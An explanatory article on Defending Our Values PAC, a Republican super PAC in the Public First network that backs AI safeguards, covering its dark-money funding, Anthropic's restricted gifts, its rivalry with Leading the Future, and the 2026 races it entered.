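# Defending Our Values PAC: a Republican super PAC for AI regulation

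## What the PAC is and why it was set up

Defending Our Values PAC is a US political committee that spends money to help Republican candidates who favour safeguards on artificial intelligence (AI). It registered on 25 November 2025 with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that oversees money in federal elections. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, leads it, according to Citation Needed, a site that tracks the technology industry's political spending. By 1 December 2026 the PAC had reported spending $7.88 million on ten candidates, all Republicans, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). It supported eight and opposed two.

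The PAC belongs to the Public First network, which Stewart set up with Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma. They were responding to Leading the Future, a network launched three months earlier with money from technology investors and executives who want light regulation and a single set of national rules. Public First wants what it calls "AI safeguards", such as transparency requirements for developers of the most powerful models.

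### Super PACs and the nonprofits behind them

A candidate for Congress may accept only a limited sum from each donor, but a super PAC may accept any amount. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) lists individuals, corporations, labour unions and other political committees as permitted donors. A super PAC may not give money to candidates or plan its spending with their campaigns. It pays for independent expenditures, such as advertisements and mailings that urge voters to support or oppose a candidate and are produced without any campaign's involvement. It reports each of these expenditures to the FEC. For example, in a report from 24 July 2026, Defending Our Values PAC (2026) recorded a television buy of $148,575 through Total Video Placements.

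This kind of spending has grown since 2010, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United v. FEC* that the government could not bar corporations from independent election spending. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the AI industry's giving ahead of the 2026 midterms at more than $180 million, including money from both sides of the debate over regulation. The Center is a watchdog group that wants the whole legal framework overturned.

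A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the US tax code, is a "social welfare" nonprofit that does not have to name its donors publicly. According to Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?*, it may work on elections as long as that work is not the majority of its activity. It may also run "issue ads" that name a candidate and praise or criticise the candidate's record on AI. If the ads avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", the nonprofit only has to give the government an annual tax filing with the total it raised, according to NOTUS.

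A network with both a nonprofit and a super PAC can take money from donors who want to keep their names out of public records and spend it on telling voters whom to choose. The donor gives to the nonprofit, which gives to the super PAC, which buys the ad. FEC records then list the nonprofit as the donor and don't name the original one, which is why such money is called "dark money".

Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* called this ironic for a group that lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave to the network openly, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard", and Transformer acknowledges that it is common in Washington. But the comparison with Leading the Future is awkward for Public First, because that rival super PAC discloses its donors. Leading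 the Future also has a dark-money nonprofit, Build American AI, but does not use it as its main tool for influencing elections.

### Leading the Future and the fight over state laws

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with a plan to spend $100 million supporting politicians friendly to the AI industry. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million*, named its chief backers as Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. By the eve of the November 2026 elections, Brockman, his wife Anna Brockman, the firm and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, had given a total of $125 million, according to Koltai's reading of FEC filings. The early money came in four gifts of $12.5 million each. Andreessen and Horowitz made theirs on 22 August 2025 and the Brockmans made theirs on 12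 September, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. The Brockmans give as individuals, and OpenAI claims to be staying out of the midterms.

Leading the Future was modelled on Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to help unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto sceptic. Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, is also a spokesman for Fairshake and once worked for the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer. The other leader, Zac Moffatt, worked on the Republican Mitt Romney's campaign.

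*Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, a post by the blogger danieleth, explains how such a group gets its way. The group's ads don't mention crypto or AI. They praise or attack a candidate on whatever voters care about most, such as healthcare or inflation. The group doesn't need to persuade the public of anything about the industry, because the ads are meant to influence other politicians, who learn that one position on AI brings friendly ads and the opposite position brings hostile ones.

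Leading the Future wants "a national regulatory framework on AI" instead of separate state rules, according to a statement quoted in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. At the launch, Vlasto and Moffatt said a "vast force" was trying to slow AI down and "erect a patchwork of regulation". An early ad from their side attacked laws like New York's AI safety act as a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI*. They argue that companies selling one product across the country should not have to follow fifty sets of rules, and that delay helps China.

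Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's tax and spending package. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI supported the moratorium, but the Senate rejected it after members of both parties objected.

The moratorium's main problem was that it removed state rules without putting federal ones in their place. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* includes a statement from Grace Gedye, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, who complained that it "doesn't offer anything in the way of new protections for consumers". Carson, one of Public First's founders, was already fighting preemption before either network existed, and joined the same appeal as president of the advocacy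 group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

The two sides' stated positions are closer than their ads suggest. The AI company Anthropic, a major donor to Public First's nonprofit, describes that group as opposing "federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards", which leaves room for a federal law with strong enough safeguards. Leading the Future also says it wants a federal law. They disagree about how much that law should require and whether states must stop legislating before it exists. Public First's people accuse Leading the Future of wanting no regulation at all and using the "federal standard" as cover. The accusation is hard to prove but has some force, because Leading the Future's biggest corporate backer had supported a moratorium with no federal standard attached.

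The White House has leaned towards the industry's side. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported at the launch that Leading the Future's position would mostly match that of David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and crypto. By February 2026 Trump had also signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president cannot repeal a state's laws by order, so full preemption still requires Congress, and Urwin's description of the order as "banning" those laws, in *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*, is too strong. Urwin also reports that Trump's push upset some of his allies, who believe in states' rights. That split was useful to a PAC that hoped to find Republicans willing to regulate AI.

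### Carson and Stewart's answer

On a Monday in late November 2025, Build American AI announced a $10 million campaign for a federal framework that would override stricter state laws. News of a rival network broke the next day, as Gizmodo's *There's an AI Industry Civil War Brewing in D.C* recounts. AI safety activists, Anthropic employees and donors with loose ties to the effective altruism movement (which promotes giving by evidence of impact) had been discussing for some time how to counter Leading the Future. They had joked about calling their effort "z16a", which swaps the first and last letters of Andreessen Horowitz's nickname, "a16z".

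Stewart brought standing among Republicans to the project. A month earlier, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, had made Stewart chair of its new AI team (*AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team*, 2025). Carson brought experience from the moratorium fight.

In their press release, the founders set a target of $50 million and promised separate Republican and Democratic super PACs, along with a nonprofit to argue for AI policy. Slashdot's *Two Former US Congressmen Announce Fundraising for Candidates Supporting AI Regulation*, citing The Hill, quotes their aim of electing candidates who would stand up to "those who aim to buy their way out of sensible AI regulation". Stewart said in the release that "this isn't a partisan issue" and called for "meaningful oversight of the most powerful technology ever created". Carson pointed to polls showing "overwhelming voter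 support for guardrails". He told the New York Times that the network eventually wanted to match Leading the Future's $100 million.

danieleth thought half the money might be enough, for two main reasons. The first dollars in a primary buy name recognition and do more than later ones, so the smaller spender gets more for each dollar. And a politician faces a hard choice when big donors are on one side and voters are on the other, but when there are big donors on both sides, the politician can simply go with the voters, who want more regulation in nearly every poll. In a June 2026 statement quoted in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), Carson made a similar promise that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards".

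danieleth also expected that spending by both networks would make voters think about AI more. This looks like the weakest part of the case. Koltai, who went through more than 300 online video ad campaigns from the 2026 elections, found that the ads of both networks often did not mention AI at all.

### Four bodies, two parties

The network has one nonprofit and three super PACs, one more than the founders had announced. The extra super PAC, Public First PAC, registered on 12 December 2025, according to Citation Needed. Its name is easily confused with that of the nonprofit, Public First Action. Citation Needed's *Public First* identifies Carson as the leader of the Democratic arm and Stewart as the leader of the Republican one, and both men co-founded the nonprofit. Defending Our Values PAC's *Statement of Organization* (2026), a registration form from 30 January 2026, names M'Liss Hadley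 of Phoenix, Arizona, as treasurer and lists Jobs and Democracy PAC and Public First as related committees.

| Body | Legal form | Candidates it backs | Received from Public First Action (Koltai) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | 501(c)(4) | Both parties | n/a |
| Public First PAC | Super PAC | Both parties | $1 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Super PAC | Democrats | $15.4 million |
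| Defending Our Values PAC | Super PAC | Republicans | $7.9 million |

Public First PAC mostly passes money to two other PACs. Of the $4.4 million it had disbursed by Koltai's count, $4 million went to Jobs and Democracy PAC, the Democratic arm, and $300,000 to Defending Our Values PAC. It also takes money from individuals, whose names then appear in FEC filings. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Public First PAC raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter of 2026, much of it from Anthropic executives and employees, and sent $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC.

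The nonprofit has transferred about $24 million to the three super PACs, less than a third of the $80 million it said in June 2026 that it had raised.

A single bipartisan super PAC could legally back candidates of either party, but advertising is one reason to have a separate arm for each. Federal rules require an ad to name the committee that paid for it, and an ad would be less persuasive in a Republican primary if that committee had just praised a Democrat for resisting Trump. Leading the Future also has separate arms, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. Koltai found an ad from Think Big praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and one from American Mission praising a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future ultimately paid for both. Public First's arms also ran ads that seemed friendly to Trump or critical of him, depending on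 the audience.

The other part of the reason is that most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes in practice, so an AI law will almost certainly need support from both parties, whichever holds the majority. A network that elected only Democratic allies would still not have enough votes to pass one.

### How the two Republican arms compare

American Mission had far more to spend than Defending Our Values PAC. Koltai puts its funding from Leading the Future at $20 million, roughly 2.4 times the $8.2 million or so that Defending Our Values PAC had received from its own network by 30 September 2026 ($7.9 million from Public First Action and $300,000 from Public First PAC). About $5 million of American Mission's money had arrived by the end of 2025, when Defending Our Values PAC was a few weeks old, and another $5 million came in the first quarter of 2026. American Mission spent $16.3 million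 by Citation Needed's tally, closer to twice what Defending Our Values PAC spent.

The Democratic arms were much closer in funding. Jobs and Democracy PAC received about $19.4 million from its network, compared with the $20 million that Koltai records for Think Big. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), which covers the period to 14 October, lists $24.5 million, so Koltai's figure for American Mission may also be low. About 70% of the money that Public First's network passed to its two party arms went to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which spent most of it on a single New York primary.

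These totals leave out some money for Republicans from both sides. Leading the Future sent $3 million to American Mission Florida, a separate state-level committee. In July 2026, Public First Action announced a $15 million project of its own to support Republican lawmakers who had backed AI guardrails, starting with more than $7 million of advertising. The Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* names four beneficiaries, including Representative Byron Donalds of Florida. Leading the Future had already funded a PAC supporting Donalds's campaign for governor.

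## Who pays for it

Defending Our Values PAC had raised $8.41 million by 30 September 2026, nearly all of it from its own network. Transformer's tracker of FEC filings lists these donors:

| Donor | Amount | Share of receipts |
|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | $7.94 million | 94.4% |
| Public First PAC | $300,000 | 3.6% |
| Jan Leike (Anthropic) | $100,000 | 1.2% |
| Todor Markov (Meta Superintelligence Labs) | $50,000 | 0.6% |
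| Three other individuals | $11,000 | 0.1% |

About 98% of the total comes from inside the network, and the PAC's filings mostly name Public First Action as the source. The five individuals together gave $161,000, slightly more than the PAC paid for the single television buy it reported in July. Leike leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as intended), and Peter Lofgren, who gave $5,000, is a researcher there.

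Public First Action gave Defending Our Values PAC its first $50,000 on 24 December 2025, according to Citation Needed. The PAC reported receipts of $5.33 million from January to 3 June 2026 and received roughly $3 million more by the end of September. Transformer's tracker still showed the September totals on 1 December, which exclude anything donors gave in the last weeks of the campaign.

### Anthropic's two gifts

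Anthropic is the only publicly identified donor to Public First Action. It announced a gift of $20 million on 12 February 2026 and a second $20 million on 21 July.

In the first announcement, Anthropic (2026) cited a poll in which 69% of Americans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. It complained that "vast resources" had gone to opposing political organisations and said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines". It wanted transparency rules, limits on preemption, export controls on AI chips, and targeted rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks.

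Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. By July, Anthropic (2026) was arguing that transparency alone was not enough. It wanted governments to be able to check companies' safety claims, impose civil penalties, and slow or block the release of models that could cause a catastrophe.

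Under the terms of the July announcement, Public First Action may use both gifts for public education and policy work, but not to influence "the election of any candidate for federal, state, or local office".

Anthropic's February announcement did not mention such a limit, and journalists assumed the first gift was campaign money. Bloomberg Government ran its story under the headline *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) more accurately called Public First Action an advocacy group, but explained the gift's importance by pointing to super PACs "raising millions to sway voters".

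The earliest public statement of a limit appeared in mid-April, two months after the gift, in Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Transformer had asked Anthropic whether the donation complied with the law that bars government contractors from making political contributions. A spokesperson replied that the company had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections". That wording is narrower than July's, which also covers state and local elections. Neither announcement gives the terms of the gifts, so it is unclear whether the limit on the first gift always covered state and local elections or was broadened later.

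Transformer argued that the confusion had helped Public First Action. If politicians believed that a fast-growing AI company backed the network, they might feel safer supporting regulation, and other donors might contribute. Transformer suggested that without Anthropic's money for elections, the network might be "less a competitive counterweight than a paper tiger". That judgment was reasonable in April, when the three super PACs had disclosed only $3.48 million in spending, but it looks too harsh now that Citation Needed has counted $23.3 million.

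Coverage of the second gift was more careful. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) described the recipient as a lobbying organisation, and Axios reported the limit along with the donation.

### Does Anthropic pay for the PAC?

Anthropic probably does not fund the PAC directly. Public First Action said it had raised $80 million by 30 June; $20 million of that had arrived in the previous ten days. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing since its first $20 million, so other donors must have given about $60 million by then. That is more than twice the roughly $24 million that the nonprofit passed to its super PACs, by Koltai's count.

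The same figures show that Anthropic had supplied about a quarter of the network's money by the end of June, and no more than 40% after its second gift. These shares count against Citation Needed's description of the network as "funded chiefly by" the company.

All of this relies on the group's own account of its fundraising, which has been vague before. In February, Carson told the New York Times that the group had raised nearly $50 million. When Transformer asked in April whether the nonprofit or the super PACs had raised that money, a spokesperson did not answer. If the $80 million also includes gifts directly to the super PACs, the nonprofit's other donors gave a few million dollars less than $60 million, which would still be plenty.

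But a restricted gift can pay for elections indirectly, by freeing other money. Suppose a nonprofit has $30 million that it can spend as it likes, and plans to spend $20 million on public education and $10 million on elections. If a company then gives it $5 million for education only, the nonprofit can use that gift for education and move $5 million of its own money from education to elections. Its election spending rises from $10 million to $15 million, even though none of the company's money is spent on elections.

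Tax law adds a second indirect effect. The nonprofit's limit on election work is usually just under half of its total spending, so spending a gift on education raises that limit. If Public First Action had spent only the $60 million from other donors, its limit would have been just under $30 million. Spending Anthropic's first $20 million as well would have raised it to just under $40 million. The group gave $24 million to super PACs, which is below either limit, so it may not have needed the increase. But it had not necessarily spent everything it raised, and according to Transformer, its real limit might be well below half of its spending.

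The restriction also does not rule out advertising about politicians. Transformer reported that Public First Action ran issue ads saying that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer", a Democrat, and asking viewers to call and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". Anthropic's money could perhaps pay for ads like these and for the nonprofit's $15 million project for Republicans.

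Public records cannot show how much money Anthropic's gifts freed for other uses. An outsider would need the nonprofit's accounts and the budget it would have had without Anthropic to work that out. The records also don't show whether the unnamed donors include Anthropic's employees or investors, who could give to the nonprofit privately without breaking the restriction on the company's own gifts.

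### The donors nobody can name

Anthropic's restriction addresses the complaint that the company is paying for the ads, but it worsens the complaint that voters don't know who is. If the money isn't Anthropic's, they know even less about where it comes from.

Transformer reported on 23 April that Public First Action had sent at least $5.5 million to its super PACs, all of which must have come from undisclosed donors because Anthropic's gift could not be used for this. That sum has since more than quadrupled. Transformer knew of other AI-related nonprofits with undisclosed donors, but Public First Action was the only one it found passing money to super PACs.

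Public First Action told Transformer that its general policy is not to comment on its donors. Its spokesperson, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, said the group was speaking up for the public "in an election that anti-regulatory voices are trying to buy". That remark is a criticism of Leading the Future and gives no reason for keeping Public First Action's own donors anonymous.

A better defence, part of which Transformer itself supplied, is that transparency about AI models helps the public judge whether the models are dangerous, while transparency about campaign money helps prevent corruption. Public First Action works on the first problem, and it isn't inconsistent for a group to demand safety disclosures from AI companies without also campaigning to change election law. Still, a voter who gets a mailer from Defending Our Values PAC has good reason to want to know who paid for it, whatever the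 mailer is about.

Transformer is not obviously hostile to the network. Its main donor is the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, and Transformer has disclosed that some Coefficient Giving employees donated to candidates the network supports.

Campaign Legal Center goes further and counts Anthropic among the companies and individuals whose money is part of "an open effort to elect candidates who will advance their preferred policies". It published this in September, after Anthropic had twice said that its gifts could not be used for elections. "Open effort" is a poor description of gifts with that restriction, though the Center may be right about their indirect effect. The Center's call for rules that would let the public trace political money to its source applies much better to the unnamed donors.

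Leading the Future names the donors to its super PAC, but the names do not always make clear who gave the money. According to Transformer, the AI company Perplexity, which is barred from spending on elections because it is a government contractor, gave $100,000 through a legally separate entity called Perplex AI.

### Staff money and the New York race

People who work at AI companies can give to super PACs in their own names, and the restriction on Anthropic's corporate gifts does not apply to them. Citation Needed lists $3.15 million from six people at Anthropic in May and June 2026:

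- Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave $1 million.
- Peter Lofgren gave $999,900.
- Shauna Kravec gave $500,000.
- Jan Leike gave $400,000.
- Nicholas Joseph gave $250,000.
- Adam Jermyn gave $5,000.

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reported that Amodei's money went to Public First PAC, which could spend it for or against candidates. Very little of this staff money can have helped Republicans. Public First PAC sent Defending Our Values PAC the $300,000 in February, almost three months before Amodei's gift. Public First PAC passed nearly everything it raised from April to June to Jobs and Democracy PAC, the Democratic arm, according to Axios.

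Anthropic's employees can also give to AnthroPAC, a conventional political action committee the company set up in April. It can donate directly to candidates of both parties. Employees fund it with voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 a year each, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

Jobs and Democracy PAC needed the money to support Alex Bores, who was running in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Bores, a state assemblymember, co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts Public First's spending for Bores at about $15 million and Leading the Future's spending against him at more than $8.1 million. Citation Needed gives a lower figure for Public First, $13.2 million. Between April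 and June, Jobs and Democracy PAC received nearly $10 million from Public First Action on top of the $3.3 million from Public First PAC, which together roughly match what Public First spent on the race.

Bores was also one of the two candidates who received the most in direct donations from Anthropic employees, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. A separate super PAC supporting him started with $50,000 from Daniel Ziegler, another Anthropic employee. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

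This one primary explains most of the network's lean towards Democrats. By Citation Needed's count, 67% of the network's spending supported Democrats, 28% supported Republicans and 4% opposed Republicans. Bores accounted for 56% of the total, and about three-quarters of the rest was spent supporting or opposing Republicans.

Even so, the network spent far more on Bores than Defending Our Values PAC spent on its ten candidates combined. The PAC spent an average of less than $800,000 per candidate. At the end of June it had just under $315,000 in the bank, while Leading the Future had $31.5 million, according to Axios.

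## The races it entered and how they ended

Defending Our Values PAC divided its $7.88 million among ten candidates, according to Transformer's tally of filings up to 1 December 2026.

| Candidate | PAC spending | Office sought | Primary or runoff | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlos De La Cruz | $1.49 million for | House, Texas 35 | Won runoff | Lost to Johnny Garcia (Democrat) |
| Celeste Maloy | $999,000 for | House, Utah 3 | Won | Beat Kent Udell (Democrat) |
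| Rhett Marques | $960,000 for | House, Alabama 2 | Won | Lost to Shomari Figures (Democrat) |
| Alexandra Mealer | $905,000 for | House, Texas 9 | Won runoff | Lost to Leticia Gutierrez (Democrat) |
| Scott Singer | $857,000 for | House, Florida 25 | Won | Lost to Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) |
| Kevin Hern | $808,000 for | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| John Cowan | $759,000 for | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
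| Daniel Franzese | $740,000 against | Probably House, Florida 25 | Probably lost to Singer | n/a |
| Pete Ricketts | $263,000 for | Senate, Nebraska | Won | Beat Dan Osborn (independent) |
| Briscoe Cain | $98,000 against | House, Texas 9 | Lost runoff to Mealer | n/a |

Hern and Cowan together received a fifth of the money, but their results are unconfirmed. The other six candidates the PAC supported all won their nominations, but only two of them, Maloy and Ricketts, won in November.

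At least $4 million of the total went into primaries and runoffs. The PAC had spent about $1.5 million on De La Cruz by mid-June, for example, then added almost nothing for the general election. On 30 September, five weeks before the vote, it had $632,871 left. Spending early was a reasonable plan for a small spender, because primary electorates are small and three of the PAC's candidates were running in districts Republicans had just redrawn so their nominee would probably win. All three candidates, however, lost in November.

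### Texas 35 and Texas 9

In 2025, after Trump called for new maps, Texas Republicans redrew five House districts to favour their party (The Texas Tribune, 2026). The PAC spent money in two of them.

Carlos De La Cruz, an Air Force veteran whose sister Monica is a Republican congresswoman, ran in the 35th district, around San Antonio, with Trump's endorsement. The PAC spent almost $480,000 on him before the March primary and about $1 million more by mid-June, presumably most of it for the May runoff. On his campaign website, he supported AI development and called for stronger export controls on chips and better security at AI labs, according to The Texas Tribune. Anthropic had also asked for export controls when it announced its first gift to the network. Neither export controls nor better lab security would meet the network's best-known demand, which is that developers disclose information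 about their models.

Republicans had drawn the district to elect a Republican. Birenbaum (2026) reported in *San Antonio U.S. House race puts Latino voters’ power on display* that by October Latino voters were moving left and had made it competitive. Johnny Garcia, a sheriff's deputy running as a Democrat, won the seat. Drusch and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Bexar County Sheriff’s Deputy Johnny Garcia captures San Antonio’s new ‘whole enchilada’*, called the district a top battleground for control of the House, yet the PAC did almost nothing there in the autumn.

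In the 9th district, in and around east Harris County, Alex Mealer (Alexandra in the PAC's filings) faced Briscoe Cain in the runoff. Mealer is a former Army captain, and Cain was one of the most conservative members of the Texas House. Governor Greg Abbott endorsed Cain, and Trump later endorsed Mealer, who won the runoff on 26 May. The PAC had spent about $234,000 on Mealer by mid-March, and the Tribune reported on the night of the runoff that the PAC had spent more than $400,000. The total eventually reached $905,000, so either the Tribune's figure missed some late spending or the PAC kept spending on Mealer after she won.

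Mealer had plenty of other help. Her campaign outspent Cain's by three to one. Club for Growth, a national conservative group, spent more than $1.1 million supporting her and opposing Cain, and two more groups ran ads attacking him. The only outside group supporting Cain spent about $85,000. Trump also endorsed Mealer, and 98% of the 302 candidates he had endorsed in 2026 primaries by mid-June had won, according to Deseret News (2026). Mealer already led by about 8 points in February and 9 points in May, according to University of Houston polls cited in NTD's *Former Oil Executive Mealer Wins GOP Nomination for New Texas House Seat*.

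Of all the PAC's choices, Mealer seems to fit its purpose least. She told the Tribune that she wanted uniform national rules with safeguards and room for innovation, and that she would help turn Trump's AI framework into law. That framework urges Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". Public First Action lists preserving the states' authority over AI among its priorities, while Leading the Future wants a single national standard. The PAC still spent about $670,000 more on Mealer after mid-March. Brian Roberts, a government professor at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Tribune that AI super PACs try to elect "kindred spirits" who already agree with them, but at least on preemption, Mealer was closer to Leading the Future. The PAC may have been satisfied by her mention of safeguards, or it may have thought she had a good chance of winning.

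American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, was the biggest AI spender in Texas's congressional races but had stayed out of these two as of mid-March. It had supported four other Republicans: Chris Gober ($747,000), Tom Sell ($579,000), Jessica Steinmann ($511,000) and Jace Yarbrough (almost $130,000).

Under its new boundaries, the 9th district would have voted for Trump by 19 points in 2024. Mealer lost it to Leticia Gutierrez, a community organiser, and conceded on election night (Marley, 2026, *Alex Mealer concedes to Leticia Gutierrez in Texas' 9th Congressional District race*). Democrats won nearly 260 House seats. Only one of their candidates flipped a district that Trump had won by a wider margin (Birenbaum and Mahajan, 2026, *How Leticia Gutierrez won a deep Trump district in Texas*).

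### Utah 3

Celeste Maloy, a sitting congresswoman, had a personal connection to the PAC through Chris Stewart. She had been chief legal counsel in his congressional office, and she won his seat after he resigned in 2023. Stewart told Deseret News that Maloy had gone through the same interview about AI legislation as any other candidate.

The PAC spent nearly $880,000 on ads for Maloy in one week in June, shortly before her primary against Phil Lyman, a former state lawmaker running to her right. Lyman complained that Maloy should have mentioned the PAC when she spoke in favour of AI data centres at a debate. "You don't need to coordinate with someone to know they're buying your steak dinner," he said. The PAC takes no position on data centres.

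Maloy had done more on AI than the PAC's two Texas candidates. Earlier in 2026, the Trump administration had blocked a Utah attempt to require risk disclosures for new AI models, and Maloy relayed messages between the state's lawmakers and the White House. That role made her useful to people who cared about the issue, but it doesn't show that she supported the disclosure rule.

Leading the Future was also active in Utah, but in a different race. Its Democratic arm, Think Big, reserved $450,000 of television ads for Ben McAdams in the Democratic primary for the 1st district.

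Maloy beat Lyman by 56,610 votes to 27,385, or about 67% to 33%, in the preliminary count (Daily Herald, *Utah Republican Primary*, 2026). Another Utah incumbent, Blake Moore, beat a conservative challenger just as quickly that night (Rikard-Bell and Higgins, *Moore and Maloy fend off conservative challengers in the Utah GOP primaries*, 2026). In November, Maloy beat the Democrat Kent Udell by 58% to 35% in initial returns (KSL, *Celeste Maloy wins election in 3rd District, AP projects*). The ads would have had to sway a very large number of voters to decide either of Maloy's races.

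### Alabama 2

Rhett Marques, a state representative, began the year running in Alabama's 1st district. In May he finished second there with 31% of the vote to Jerry Carl's 40%, according to Poor, the editor of the Alabama site 1819 News. That result did not count, because Alabama was changing its map and Governor Kay Ivey had called new primaries for 11 August. Marques then entered the 2nd district primary.

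The new map eliminated one of Alabama's two majority-Black districts and removed the city of Mobile from the 2nd District, according to CBS News' *Trump-backed candidate wins crowded GOP primary*. That made re-election harder for Shomari Figures, the Democrat who held the seat.

Trump and Senator Katie Britt endorsed Marques. The PAC's support became public on 20 July, three weeks before the primary, in a Fox News story reprinted as KOTA's *Two House races take center stage* (2026). The story wrongly called Marques and Singer the PAC's "first campaign investments". They were the first in a new round of spending, and the PAC had already been spending in Texas before the March primary. The PAC expected both to be among Congress's strongest advocates for taking on Big Tech, protecting children online and outpacing China, according to the story, which mentioned no bill, vote or statement on AI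 by either candidate.

Marques won 16,411 votes, or 50.03%, against five opponents. The runner-up, Hampton Harris, received 21.65%, according to Alabama Political Reporter's *Rhett Marques wins GOP nomination in redrawn 2nd Congressional District* (2026). Barrett and Tinker's *Alabama special primary roundup* (2026) reported turnout of just over 5% in Alabama's four special primaries. The PAC's $960,000 comes to about $58 per vote for Marques.

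Ads could make a real difference in an electorate that small. But there was no runoff, according to WBHM's *2026 Alabama primary runoff election results* (2026), so Marques only had to come first, and he won by more than 9,000 votes.

Figures won in November despite the new map. The PAC had spent its money on the primary, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). White also counts more than $200,000 that cryptocurrency groups spent supporting Marques or opposing Figures, but lists no spending by Leading the Future.

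### Florida 25 and Nebraska

Scott Singer entered a crowded Republican primary on 18 August with an endorsement from Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier. The Fox News story reported that Trump had endorsed Marques but did not mention a Trump endorsement for Singer, so Singer may have needed the PAC's help more than its other nominees did.

Daniel Franzese was probably one of Singer's rivals. He was the Republican nominee for a House seat in the same part of Florida in 2022, and the PAC's only other attack spending, against Cain in Texas, also targeted an opponent of a candidate it supported. If Franzese was in this race, the PAC spent about $1.6 million on it, more than on any other, with nearly half going to attacks.

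Singer won the nomination and lost to the Democratic incumbent, Jared Moskowitz.

The PAC spent less on Pete Ricketts, a sitting senator from Nebraska, than on any other candidate it supported, and it spent that money on his primary. In November he won an unexpectedly hard race against Dan Osborn, an independent. The PAC deserves little credit for that win, because Fairshake's network spent $13.5 million against Osborn in the general election, about fifty times what the PAC had spent on Ricketts. White thinks crypto groups valued Ricketts's seat on the Senate Banking Committee.

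### Why a win rate is weak evidence

In the primaries with confirmed results, every candidate the PAC backed won, but two-thirds of those nominees lost in November. Neither figure measures the effect of the ads, which would require knowing how each candidate would have done without them.

A super PAC can raise its win rate just by backing favourites. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, reports that Fairshake claimed victory in 86 of its 93 races, or about 92%. It won all 74 races where its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

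Suppose one PAC backs ten candidates who each have an 85% chance of winning, and its ads raise that chance to 95%. It can expect nine or ten wins, one of them because of its ads. Another PAC backs ten candidates who each have a 30% chance, and its ads raise that to 45%. It can expect only four or five wins, so its record will look much worse, even though its ads added an average of one and a half wins, more than the first PAC's did.

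Defending Our Values PAC's primary record looks more like the first case. Trump had endorsed De La Cruz, Mealer and Marques, and Maloy and Ricketts already held office. Of the six nominees, only Singer seems to have had neither advantage. The PAC may have affected the result of the Florida primary, and perhaps the first round in Texas 35, where it got involved early and De La Cruz had to reach a runoff. It is hard to see how the other results would have changed without the PAC.

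The PAC had spent $4.2 million on the four nominees who lost in November and less than $1.3 million on the two who won, but the losses are weak evidence that its ads failed. Most of the ads with a known date ran in primaries, months earlier, and Republicans were losing seats across the country. A national swing large enough to flip a district Trump won by 19 points would have beaten many candidates regardless of their primary ads. The losses do show that the PAC, like the Republicans who drew the districts, overestimated how safe its seats were.

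### Was it a "crushing blow"?

After the election, Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", Stan reported. The best evidence for this claim is the Senate race in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing the Republican Darline Graham, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. White puts the AI money behind Graham at nearly $4.1 million, including the primary runoff.

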